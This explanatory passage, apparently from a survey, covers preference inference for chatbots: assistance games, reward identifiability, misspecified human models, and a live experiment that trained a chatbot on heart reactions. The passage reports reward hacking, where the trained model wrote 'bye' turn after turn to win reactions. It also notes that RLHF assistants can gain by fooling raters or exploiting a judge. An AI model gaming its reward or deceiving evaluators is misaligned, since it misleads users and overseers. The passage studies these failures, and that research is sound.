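| Description (CIPHER, PROSE, PREDICT) | A few edits or texts from that user | Yes | Yes, by rewriting it |
| Summary for a reward model (PLUS) | Choices from many users, then a few conversations with this one | Yes | In principle, but the researchers only suggest this |
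| Direction in activations (UPSHIFT) | Many conversations with follow-up messages | No | Only indirectly, by giving more feedback |

Being able to rewrite a description helps only if people's corrections are accurate. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Two films differ in so many ways that one choice between them reveals little about the reason for it. The researchers therefore had a language model write possible reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and grouped these reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour. Explaining people's choices with these dimensions rather than ten random ones improved predictions of their other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

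After each of 20 choices, some participants also saw three inferences about themselves, for example that they loved emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The estimated preferences θ then minimised

−log P(choices | θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ is the participant's own account, averaged over their corrections. The second term discourages extreme preferences (λ here is only a weight on that term), and the third pulls the estimate towards what the participant said. The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to the accuracy of the ten-dimension model.

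| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Participants preferred the corrected profile in all four cases, including the one where the corrections did not improve predictions. A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. Corrections helped most after only a few choices, so a developer might do best to ask for them when a user is new.

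### Preferences applied where they do not belong

A correctly inferred preference can still make an answer worse. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) describe a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. An assistant that has stored the preference may recommend fast tracks.

The researchers gave models a request and one remembered preference, and asked whether the preference should decide the answer, influence it or be ignored. People correctly identified 86% of the preferences that should have been ignored. DeepSeek-V3 identified 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences together, people correctly dismissed all of them in 75% of cases, while GPT-5 never did.

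Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The results for the three larger models fit that conclusion, but the smallest model had the lowest score with a single preference, so the pattern is not clear. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

Looking up preferences by similarity, as CIPHER does, won't prevent such mistakes, because sleep music and dance music are similar topics. The researchers' remedy is to model how the user chose their words:

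P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) · P(intent | memory).

Someone who wanted lively music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the first factor outweighs the remembered preference. This improved the models' accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the failures the researchers collected from a commercial assistant.

### Assistance games

If an assistant is still unsure what a user prefers after considering the evidence, it can also ask. In assistance games, asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions, and the assistant chooses it when it is worth more than the alternatives. The best-known assistance game is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016.

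The game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share a reward function. The function depends on parameters θ, such as "wants short answers", which only the person knows at first. At each step t, the situation is s_t, the person takes action h_t and the assistant takes action a_t. Both try to maximise

E[Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ)],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the actions are messages. The assistant never sees θ, so its policy can depend only on what has happened in the game. The person may also act partly to teach, for example by explaining a preference that will matter later.

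The assistant can decide whether to ask a question by comparing the expected value of asking with that of answering at once. Suppose an answer of the right length is worth 1 to the student and one of the wrong length is worth 0, and the assistant gives probability p to the student wanting a short one. If it answers at once, it picks the likelier length, and the expected value is max(p, 1 − p). If it asks first and the student answers truthfully, the expected value is 1 − c, where c is the value lost by interrupting the student. It should therefore ask if c is smaller than both p and 1 − p. The table uses the probabilities from the report's first example, with c = 0.2.

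| What the student has done | p | Value of answering at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Stayed silent after a long answer | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Complained about a long answer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

After the complaint, the assistant is sure enough to go ahead. But it should ask if the student is going to make ten similar requests and give no other feedback, because guessing loses 0.14 each time, or 1.4 in total, while asking loses 0.2 only once.

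The reply also has to be reliable. If students describe their own preference correctly only 85% of the time, asking after a complaint is useless because the reply wouldn't change what the assistant does. Even if the student said "long", the probability that they wanted a short answer would still be 52%.

The assistant has more reason to ask when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose it can send the student's email and is 95% sure that the student wants it sent. Sending the email is worth 1 if the student wants it sent and −10 if not, and not sending it is worth 0. Sending at once is worth 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 on average, while asking first is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, where 0.20 is the amount deducted for asking.

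Training a reward model and then freezing it removes most of this reasoning. If half of all users want short answers, a reward model trained on judgments of single responses might score short and long answers 0.5 each, and a clarifying question close to 0 because it doesn't answer the request. The policy would learn to guess which length the user wants. A developer could have annotators reward questions, but then the policy would learn to ask even when the user's reply wouldn't change its response. In an assistance game, a question earns reward only by leading to better actions later.

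*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes another difference between RLHF and assistance games. RLHF rewards an assistant for good ratings, so the assistant can gain by fooling the person giving them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, which fooling them doesn't change.

### AssistanceZero

Researchers had previously solved only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

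A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and chooses the most promising, much as a chess program does.

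The researchers also needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, and they had recordings of only 18 building sessions by five people. After three minutes, real people building alone had finished 25% of a house. Simulated people that only maximised reward had finished about 80%, and one that imitated the recordings had finished 9%. One that combined imitation with planning had finished 26%, so the researchers used that model.

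This simulated person took 245 actions to build a house alone, 241 with an assistant fine-tuned on a human expert's behaviour, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house itself. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero would remove the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two. The researchers didn't compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game because a single action, such as a step to the left, can't be judged on its own.

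### Goals written during the conversation

In Minecraft, the researchers could describe every possible goal as an arrangement of blocks, but nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot's users might want. People also often work out what they want as they talk. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces θ with a changing set of goals written in natural language. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies. The paper calls this an open-universe assistance game and introduces a method for playing it, called GOOD.

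An earlier version of GOOD, described in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), used a language model as the human model. Suppose the shopper says "I'd like something sweet". The language model plays a person who wants cocoa and then one who wants noodles, and GOOD measures how probable the sentence is in each role. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001, and both goals were equally likely before, cocoa is about 95% likely. The model also plays a person with no stated goal. If the sentence is most probable in that role, the list of candidate goals probably lacks the shopper's real one, and GOOD proposes new goals.

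The later version has a language model compare two sets of goals at a time and keeps those that win most often. On 30 multiple-choice questions, this method picked the right goal every time from a list of 20 that included it. Asking a model directly for the likeliest goal, or for a probability for each, succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write the list itself, every method was right only about a third of the time, so thinking of the right goal was much harder than choosing it from a list.

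In shopping, household-robot and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat an assistant that had the whole conversation in its prompt, though it cost slightly more per round. The users were simulated and language models gave the scores, but human raters ranked the methods similarly in a small check.

### Proposals a person can evaluate

An assistant can also learn by proposing something and seeing whether the user accepts it. A programmer may reject a large rewrite because it is bad, or because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model both reasons:

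P(accept) = σ(κ · [gain − ρ · g(d)]).

Here "gain" is how much better the proposal is for the user, d is how far the proposal is from what they have now, and g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to check. The coefficient ρ measures how much this difficulty deters the user, and κ corresponds to β in Boltzmann rationality.

In the researchers' example, the gain equals d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The user accepts a change of size 1 with probability 0.62, size 2 with 0.50, and size 3 with 0.18. But a response to the change of size 3 gives about three times as much information about ρ as a response to the change of size 2. Very small changes give little information because anyone can check them, and very large ones because almost everyone rejects them. Zhu and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one the user will probably reject.

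The planner looks two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each possible response. In a simulated task where good proposals were hard to check, it reached the user's goal in 51.5% of attempts, compared with 21.5% for a planner that learned about the user but looked only one step ahead. A planner given the user's parameters succeeded in 99% of attempts. When proposals were easier to check, looking two proposals ahead did not help.

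In a second task, an early test proposal could reveal which of two goals the user preferred. The planner always made such a proposal and succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for the short-sighted planner. All the simulated users behaved exactly as the planner's formula assumed, so the conditions were as favourable to it as possible.

### Obstacles to use in commercial chatbots

Ma and colleagues note that nobody had applied assistance games to modern language model agents. Their method approximates the game and is not guaranteed to find the best policy. One reason is the computation required. Zhu and colleagues' planner checks every pair of proposals, every response and every combination of user parameters on a grid. That is possible with a few dozen options, but a chatbot can write almost any text.

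A second obstacle is that training requires the true goal. AssistanceZero could learn because the researchers had the plans of the houses, but a chat log doesn't include what the user wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest starting from a large collection of written tasks. One language model would play a person with a given task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judge would know the task, the assistant would gain little by deceiving the simulated user, though it might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

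Researchers have begun to train small models in a similar way. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes assistants with 1.5 billion parameters that were trained in conversations with simulated users. Every trained version satisfied more of the requirements on a benchmark than the original model did. Assistants did better when the reward came from the simulated user rather than a separate judge.

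The simulated users may be the hardest part to get right. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) notes that language models trained as assistants make unusually cooperative users who state their requests in an orderly way, while real people are often indirect and inconsistent. An assistant that practises with such users will learn to expect prompt, accurate answers, and may then ask too many questions. Researchers can measure this harm by training assistants that differ only in the simulated user they practised with, then testing them on other users, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does.

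A company would also have to estimate c, the penalty for asking a question, which probably varies between users and tasks. It could ask a clarifying question in a random sample of ambiguous conversations, then measure how many users answer, how many leave, and how much less those who stay have to correct the model.

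## What feedback leaves undetermined

Even with unlimited feedback, a developer can infer the wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes. First, several reward functions may predict exactly the same behaviour, so the developer can't tell which is the true one even if their model of human behaviour is correct. Second, that model may be wrong, in which case more data can make the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

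### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

If people always choose the best option, a reward function that scores every response at zero explains anything they do, because it makes every response equally good. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal, and that set always includes the constant ones. Martin points out in a university lecture, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that multiplying a reward function by five doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

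Boltzmann rationality removes some of this ambiguity. A Boltzmann-rational student with a constant reward would choose at random, so one who picks the polite email 73% of the time must prefer it. With β = 1, the rate also shows how strong the preference is, because a reward gap of 1 produces a rate of 73% and a gap of 3 produces 95%.

But some changes to a reward function leave even noisy behaviour the same. The best known is *potential shaping*:

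R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the conversation before the response a, s′ is the conversation after it, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ is any function of the conversation so far. Each turn adds a value of Φ that the next turn subtracts, so the total reward changes only by an amount fixed at the start.

Suppose a user's reward is 1 if a conversation solves their problem and 0 if it doesn't. A second reward function also adds 0.5 for a clarifying question and subtracts 0.5 at the next step. Without discounting (γ = 1), these changes cancel, and the total is still 1 if the problem is solved and 0 if it isn't. A user who plans ahead would behave identically under both functions, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether they like being asked questions.

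Economists studied the same problem under another name. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity, provided that we know how much the person discounts future rewards and how the world responds to their actions. However, their result covers only rewards that depend on just the situation and the action. If the reward also depends on what happens next, behaviour determines only its average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a student doesn't mind whether the chatbot puts a joke in emails to friends, and half the friends laugh at the jokes. The student may not care about jokes, or may gain 1 when a friend laughs and lose 1 when one doesn't, because the reward averages zero in both cases.

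### What each kind of data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what would remain ambiguous about the reward function even with unlimited data of each kind. The table restates the paper's main results in terms of conversations.

| What the developer observes | What stays open |
|---|---|
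| The choices of a perfectly rational person | Any change that keeps the same choices best |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person makes each choice | Shaping, and changes that average out over what happens next |
| Noisy comparisons of whole conversations | Shaping that adds the same amount to every conversation, and rewards in situations that never arise |
| Noisy comparisons of any two parts of conversations | Only rewards for events that can't happen |
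| Error-free comparisons of any two parts | The scale, and in some cases everything except the order |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about preferences than error-free ones. If someone always picks the better response, their choices show only how they rank the responses. Boltzmann-style mistakes also show how far apart the responses are in value, provided the mistakes have exactly the assumed form and β is known.

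The fourth row is also impractical for most developers, because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. It would require people to compare a good email with a good recipe, or with no answer at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons identify differences in reward only among the kinds of response that people have compared.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

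A developer doesn't need the exact reward function if every candidate that fits the data leads to the same decision. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged, because the factor exp(10/λ) multiplies every response's weight and cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities. Skalse and colleagues found that, for most kinds of data, all the candidates that fit the data share the same optimal policies, as long as the environment stays the same.

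How the developer uses the reward also matters. Doubling the rewards still ranks the polite email first, but with λ = 1 it raises the trained policy's probability of writing that email from 0.80 to 0.92. In the clarifying-question example, both reward functions favour the same behaviour if training maximises the total reward over a conversation, but if training scores each response separately, the second function would teach the model to ask unnecessary questions for the 0.5.

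Knowing only how a user ranks outcomes may not be enough to choose an action when the outcome is uncertain. In the earlier example, an assistant that was 95% sure a student wanted an email sent did better to send it than to do nothing, because an unwanted email had a value of only −10. If that value were −30, the ranking would be the same, but the assistant should not send it, because the expected value would be 0.95 − 1.50 = −0.55.

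Ambiguity in feedback causes the most trouble in new situations. Suppose a student gives feedback only on emails to professors, where the polite drafts are also the formal ones. A reward for politeness and a reward for formality fit this feedback equally well, but they rank drafts of a birthday message to the student's sister differently. More feedback of the same kind won't distinguish the two rewards, so the ranking of the birthday drafts depends on which pattern the reward model happens to learn.

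A change in how people respond can have the same effect. If the student starts writing to a comedy club where 80% of readers laugh, the joke is worth 0.6 under one of the two explanations above and still 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on what happens next, and the data show only averages, the inferred reward can take any value wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one.

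### Reducing the ambiguity with more kinds of data

Combining two kinds of data helps if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues prove this, but add that most kinds of data share similar ambiguities within a single environment. Data from several environments are more promising. For instance, if a user likes long answers on a laptop but not through a voice assistant, that is some evidence about whether they value detail or just don't mind scrolling.

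Ratings can also supply information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the reward of each response as a bell curve with a mean and a spread, so a response can be good on average but divisive. Comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the spread. For example, if two responses each have a spread of 1 and their means differ by 1, people prefer the one with the higher mean 76% of the time, and the percentage is the same if the spreads and the difference are all 2.

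The remedy is to ask how often each response passes two fixed thresholds. Suppose "acceptable" means a reward above 0 and "good" means a reward above 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. The paper proves that two such thresholds are enough and confirms it in a simulation. The proof assumes the thresholds are fixed, but real users may disagree about what "acceptable" means.

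### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

So far we have assumed that the human model is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could learn if it had to infer both the human model and the preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The machine only has to split this behaviour into R and p.

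Any reward function at all is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner ignores R and produces the behaviour anyway. Three explanations show how different the possibilities are:

- The person is rational and has reward R.
- The person is anti-rational, always choosing what is worst for them, and has reward −R.
- The person has no preferences and follows a fixed rule.

The machine therefore has almost no guarantee of doing well. Whatever it does for the person, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

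Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue as follows:

1. A program that contains a planner and a reward function can produce the behaviour by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
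2. The fixed-rule explanation is just the behaviour plus a reward of zero, so it is close to the simplest possible.
3. Turning a rational person with reward R into an anti-rational one with reward −R takes two minus signs, so these explanations are about equally simple.
4. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to describe human biases in detail, which makes it longer than the fixed rule.

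The last step is a conjecture. The evidence cited for it is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions. The other steps depend on a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in any ordinary language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the simplicity argument work either.

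### A user who keeps asking for flattery

A hypothetical user shares poems with a chatbot and asks for praise 95% of the time and honest criticism 5% of the time. The table gives the reward for praise when the reward for honest criticism is set to 0.

| Explanation | Reward for praise | How the user chooses | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | Usually picks what they like, β = 3 | Praise the poems |
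| Anti-rational | −1 | Usually picks what they dislike, β = −3 | Criticise them |
| Rule-following | 0 | Asks for praise 19 times in 20 out of habit | Either |
| Short-sighted | +1 today, −3 later because the poems don't improve | Ignores the later cost, β = 3 | Criticise them |

Each explanation predicts the same 95%. The anti-rational one is implausible, but we can't tell from the chat log whether this user is rational or short-sighted. A developer who chooses wrongly between those two will train the chatbot to do the opposite of what would help.

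### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Most developers assume that people are roughly rational. They can reasonably require β to be positive, which rules out the anti-rational explanation. But if they also assume that people take later effects into account, as in the standard model, they rule out the short-sighted explanation, which may be the true one.

*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to measure how much such a mistake harms the inference. One simulated person walks towards a nearby reward because they can see only a few steps ahead. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as a distant one that the person never noticed. Across the types of irrationality tested, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)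 raises the more basic objection that people may hold values they can't weigh against each other, and may construct their preferences while choosing.

Combining kinds of feedback helps less here than it did with a known human model. An anti-rational user would also give a thumbs-up to responses they dislike, and a short-sighted one would give a thumbs-up to praise. If the developer asks a month later, the short-sighted user may say they wish the chatbot had been more critical. That is useful evidence only if the developer assumes the later judgment is a better guide to what the user wants than the original requests.

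A developer could also learn people's biases from tasks with known goals. Suppose the developer gives participants poems to improve for a competition, and 40% still ask for praise. If 80% of people who want only praise ask for it, and users are equally likely to have either goal, a user who asks for praise has a 67% chance of wanting only praise. If just 5% of the participants had asked for praise, that chance would be 94%. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that training on behaviour paired with known rewards eventually gives the best possible inferences, as long as people behave the same way in deployment. But participants may not care about a competition that someone else chose for them.

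The last option is to get the assumptions from a language model. Stuart Russell had questioned whether the impossibility result mattered in practice, because it would be ridiculous to think Garry Kasparov was trying to lose a game he won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong replied that the context makes it ridiculous, since Kasparov might well try to lose to his young daughter. Language models are trained on many descriptions of what people do and why, so Armstrong suggested prompting them about people's motives. GPT-3, an early model, generated the answer that Kasparov wanted to win the match for prize money but probably wanted to encourage his daughter when he played her.

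In the discussion that followed, a commenter proposed asking the language model how a person with a given goal would behave, rather than asking it for the goal, and then applying Bayes' rule, much as GOOD did with the shopper who wanted something sweet. This may be safer because descriptions of behaviour are common, while text that correctly states someone's true goal is rare. But the developer still has to list the possible goals, and a model that writes sensibly about "flourishing" may have learned a different concept from the one people have in mind.

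Some newer evidence suggests that language models can predict what people tend to prefer. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presented pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would choose. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Predicting the majority's choice would be enough to achieve this. If 70% of people choose the first life, a model that always chooses it agrees with a random person 70% of the time, whereas two random people agree only 58% of the time.

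The study also examines what people choose, not whether their choices serve their goals. A language model can supply a sensible guess that people who share poems often want both encouragement and advice, but that guess doesn't establish which of the two this poet needs.

### Which errors a human model can tolerate

Since no human model is exactly right, developers need to know which errors do the most harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong model still leads to the right conclusion with unlimited data:

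- A developer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee if people deviate from it in any way.
- A developer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies if people choose the best action most often, however the other choices are distributed.
- To rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best ones, the developer needs people to be Boltzmann-rational. The assumed β can be wrong.

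Boltzmann rationality is therefore a fairly forgiving assumption, but it fails for the short-sighted poet, whose most common choice is the worse one. The guarantee about β also holds only if the true β is the same for every choice. If users choose reliably between emails (β = 3) and poorly between answers about drug interactions (β = 0.3), a developer who assumes β = 1 everywhere will overestimate the strength of preferences about emails threefold and underestimate the others by about the same factor. The inferred reward will still rank the right response highest for each prompt, but training will give much more weight to the emails.

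*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large the errors in an inferred reward function can get. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, and proves that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can produce a very large distance. For example, a user whose reward is 0.01 higher for a polite email than for a blunt one picks the polite email 50.25% of the time. If the blunt email's reward is 0.01 higher instead, the user picks the polite one 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed rate reverses the inferred preference.

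This example is less alarming than the theorem because a user with such a weak preference loses little if the developer infers the opposite. When the preference is strong, the same kind of error does little damage. If the developer records 94% instead of 95%, the estimated gap falls from 2.94 to 2.75.

A wrong discount is a more serious problem. Skalse and Abate show that if the assumed discount is even slightly off, the distance between the two reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. This is because shaping cancels out only under the right discount. If the person's discount is 0.99 and the developer assumes 0.989, a shaping term of 1,000 leaves an error of 1, as large as the difference between the polite and the blunt email. The guarantee also fails if the developer is slightly wrong about how the world responds to actions.

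These are worst cases that depend on very large shaping terms, and the researchers suggest that limiting the allowed reward functions might rule some of them out. A reward model that scores each response separately also has no discount to get wrong, but it can't represent a user who accepts a harder explanation now so they need less help later.

### Worst-case and ordinary errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found a worst case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but argue that it is unlikely in practice. For any recorded dataset with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the developer assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person is unusually drawn to the exact actions in the dataset, but not to any others, even very similar ones.

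They then prove a more encouraging result. Let θ* be the parameters of the true reward function and θ̂ the developer's estimate. Under certain conditions,

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour).

If c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, and halving the divergence halves this limit. The main condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The condition is often plausible, but the researchers give a simple navigation task where it fails.

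Their experiments support the encouraging result. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal of unknown value. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others undervalued later rewards. In both cases, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play would infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players and mixed it with a model of near-perfect play in different proportions. As the assumed behaviour moved closer to the players' real behaviour, the error in the pad's inferred position fell, with no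 sign of a sudden failure.

Skalse and Abate criticise the proof for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. This hardly matters in the experiments, because the only unknown was a single meaningful number, such as the pad's position. A chatbot's reward model has millions of parameters or more, so a developer can't count on the same steady improvement.

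### Checks across human models

A developer can test how much the conclusions depend on the human model by changing it:

1. Write down several plausible human models before fitting any of them.
2. Fit a reward function to the same feedback under each model.
3. Take prompts that were not in the data, sample several responses to each, and score them with every reward function.
4. Count how often the reward functions disagree about the best response, and read the cases where they do.

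The comparison should use rankings within each prompt, not raw scores.

In the earlier example of long answers, the chance that a silent user wanted a short answer was 12% under the model that ignored the effort of complaining and 42% under the model that included it. Long answers are the better choice for silent users under both models, so the developer doesn't need to know which model is right. But if 60% of all users want short answers, rather than half, the figures become 17% and 52%. The better choice then depends on the model, so a survey of silent users is worth its cost.

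Simulated feedback gives a second check. The developer chooses a reward function, simulates feedback from users with a known bias, and fits another reward function to that feedback under the usual human model. Increasing the bias step by step, as Hong and colleagues did in their simulations, shows how strong it has to be before the favoured response changes. If the favoured response changes when 5% of simulated users ask for praise they would later regret, the developer should find out how common such users are.

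The developer can look for ambiguity, as opposed to a wrong human model, by keeping the human model fixed and training several reward models from different random starting points. If the reward models disagree on new prompts, the feedback probably leaves those questions open. Agreement is weaker evidence that the feedback settles a question, because similar networks may generalise in the same way even when it doesn't. Agreement between human models has the same limitation. If they all include the assumption that users ask for what is good for them, the rewards inferred with them will all favour praising the poet.

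When plausible models of a user's preferences disagree, the developer can look for a response that does reasonably well under each. Suppose praise is worth 1 to the poet and criticism 0 if they want only praise, and these values are reversed if they want to improve. Praise with one specific suggestion might be worth 0.7 in both cases. If the two explanations are equally likely, the mixed response is worth 0.7 on average, while praise or criticism alone is worth 0.5. The poet's reaction to the suggestion would also be new evidence about which explanation is right.

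## Updating the deployed model

Developers can use inferred preferences to update a model in two ways. One method uses a reward model to train the policy, as in RLHF. The other updates the policy directly from users' follow-up messages, without a reward model. Meta has tested the reward-model method on live users of its chatbot, while the evidence for the direct method comes from recorded conversations and simulated users.

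### Training on heart reactions

Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, or one extra heart for someone who sent ten messages, had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is equivalent to a 52% chance of returning instead of 50%. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but people who already like a product may both react more and return more, so the hearts may not reflect better responses.

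Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training set of one million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest response, and whether the user gave that response a heart. The researchers used these examples to train a network called P[Love] to predict how likely a response is to get a heart. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or simply never pressed the button.

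Hearts also come from unrelated conversations, whereas reward models are normally trained on comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. The network might so learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which responses are better. To test this, the researchers took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and trained a reward model on those responses and their individual labels. Its accuracy at picking the better of two responses was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs.

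P[Love] also predicted well what would happen after a release. The researchers scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the changes in live heart rates. However, nobody had trained those versions to score well on P[Love], and a score can stop being a good predictor once a model is trained on it.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and was trained on the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty. In all three versions, the score gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both learned from annotators. The weight on P[Love] differed between versions and was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

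| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger increase is well beyond chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The smaller increase is less certain, with an interval of 1% to 19%. Both intervals treat prompts as independent, but one user can send dozens, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The average P[Love] score rose by 18% and 33%, more than the live heart rate did in either case.

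Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because adding a constant to every helpfulness score would change them without changing which responses annotators prefer. The difference between two scores is more meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original model's response about 56% of the time.

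### Why the model learned to say goodbye

Because users often gave hearts to end a conversation, messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. P[Love] learned this association, and the policy learned to write messages that P[Love] scored highly. But the goodbyes in the data came at the end of pleasant conversations, and writing "bye" earlier doesn't make a conversation pleasant.

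The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, usually when the user had typed something unclear. In another case, when a user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, probably because a question keeps the conversation open.

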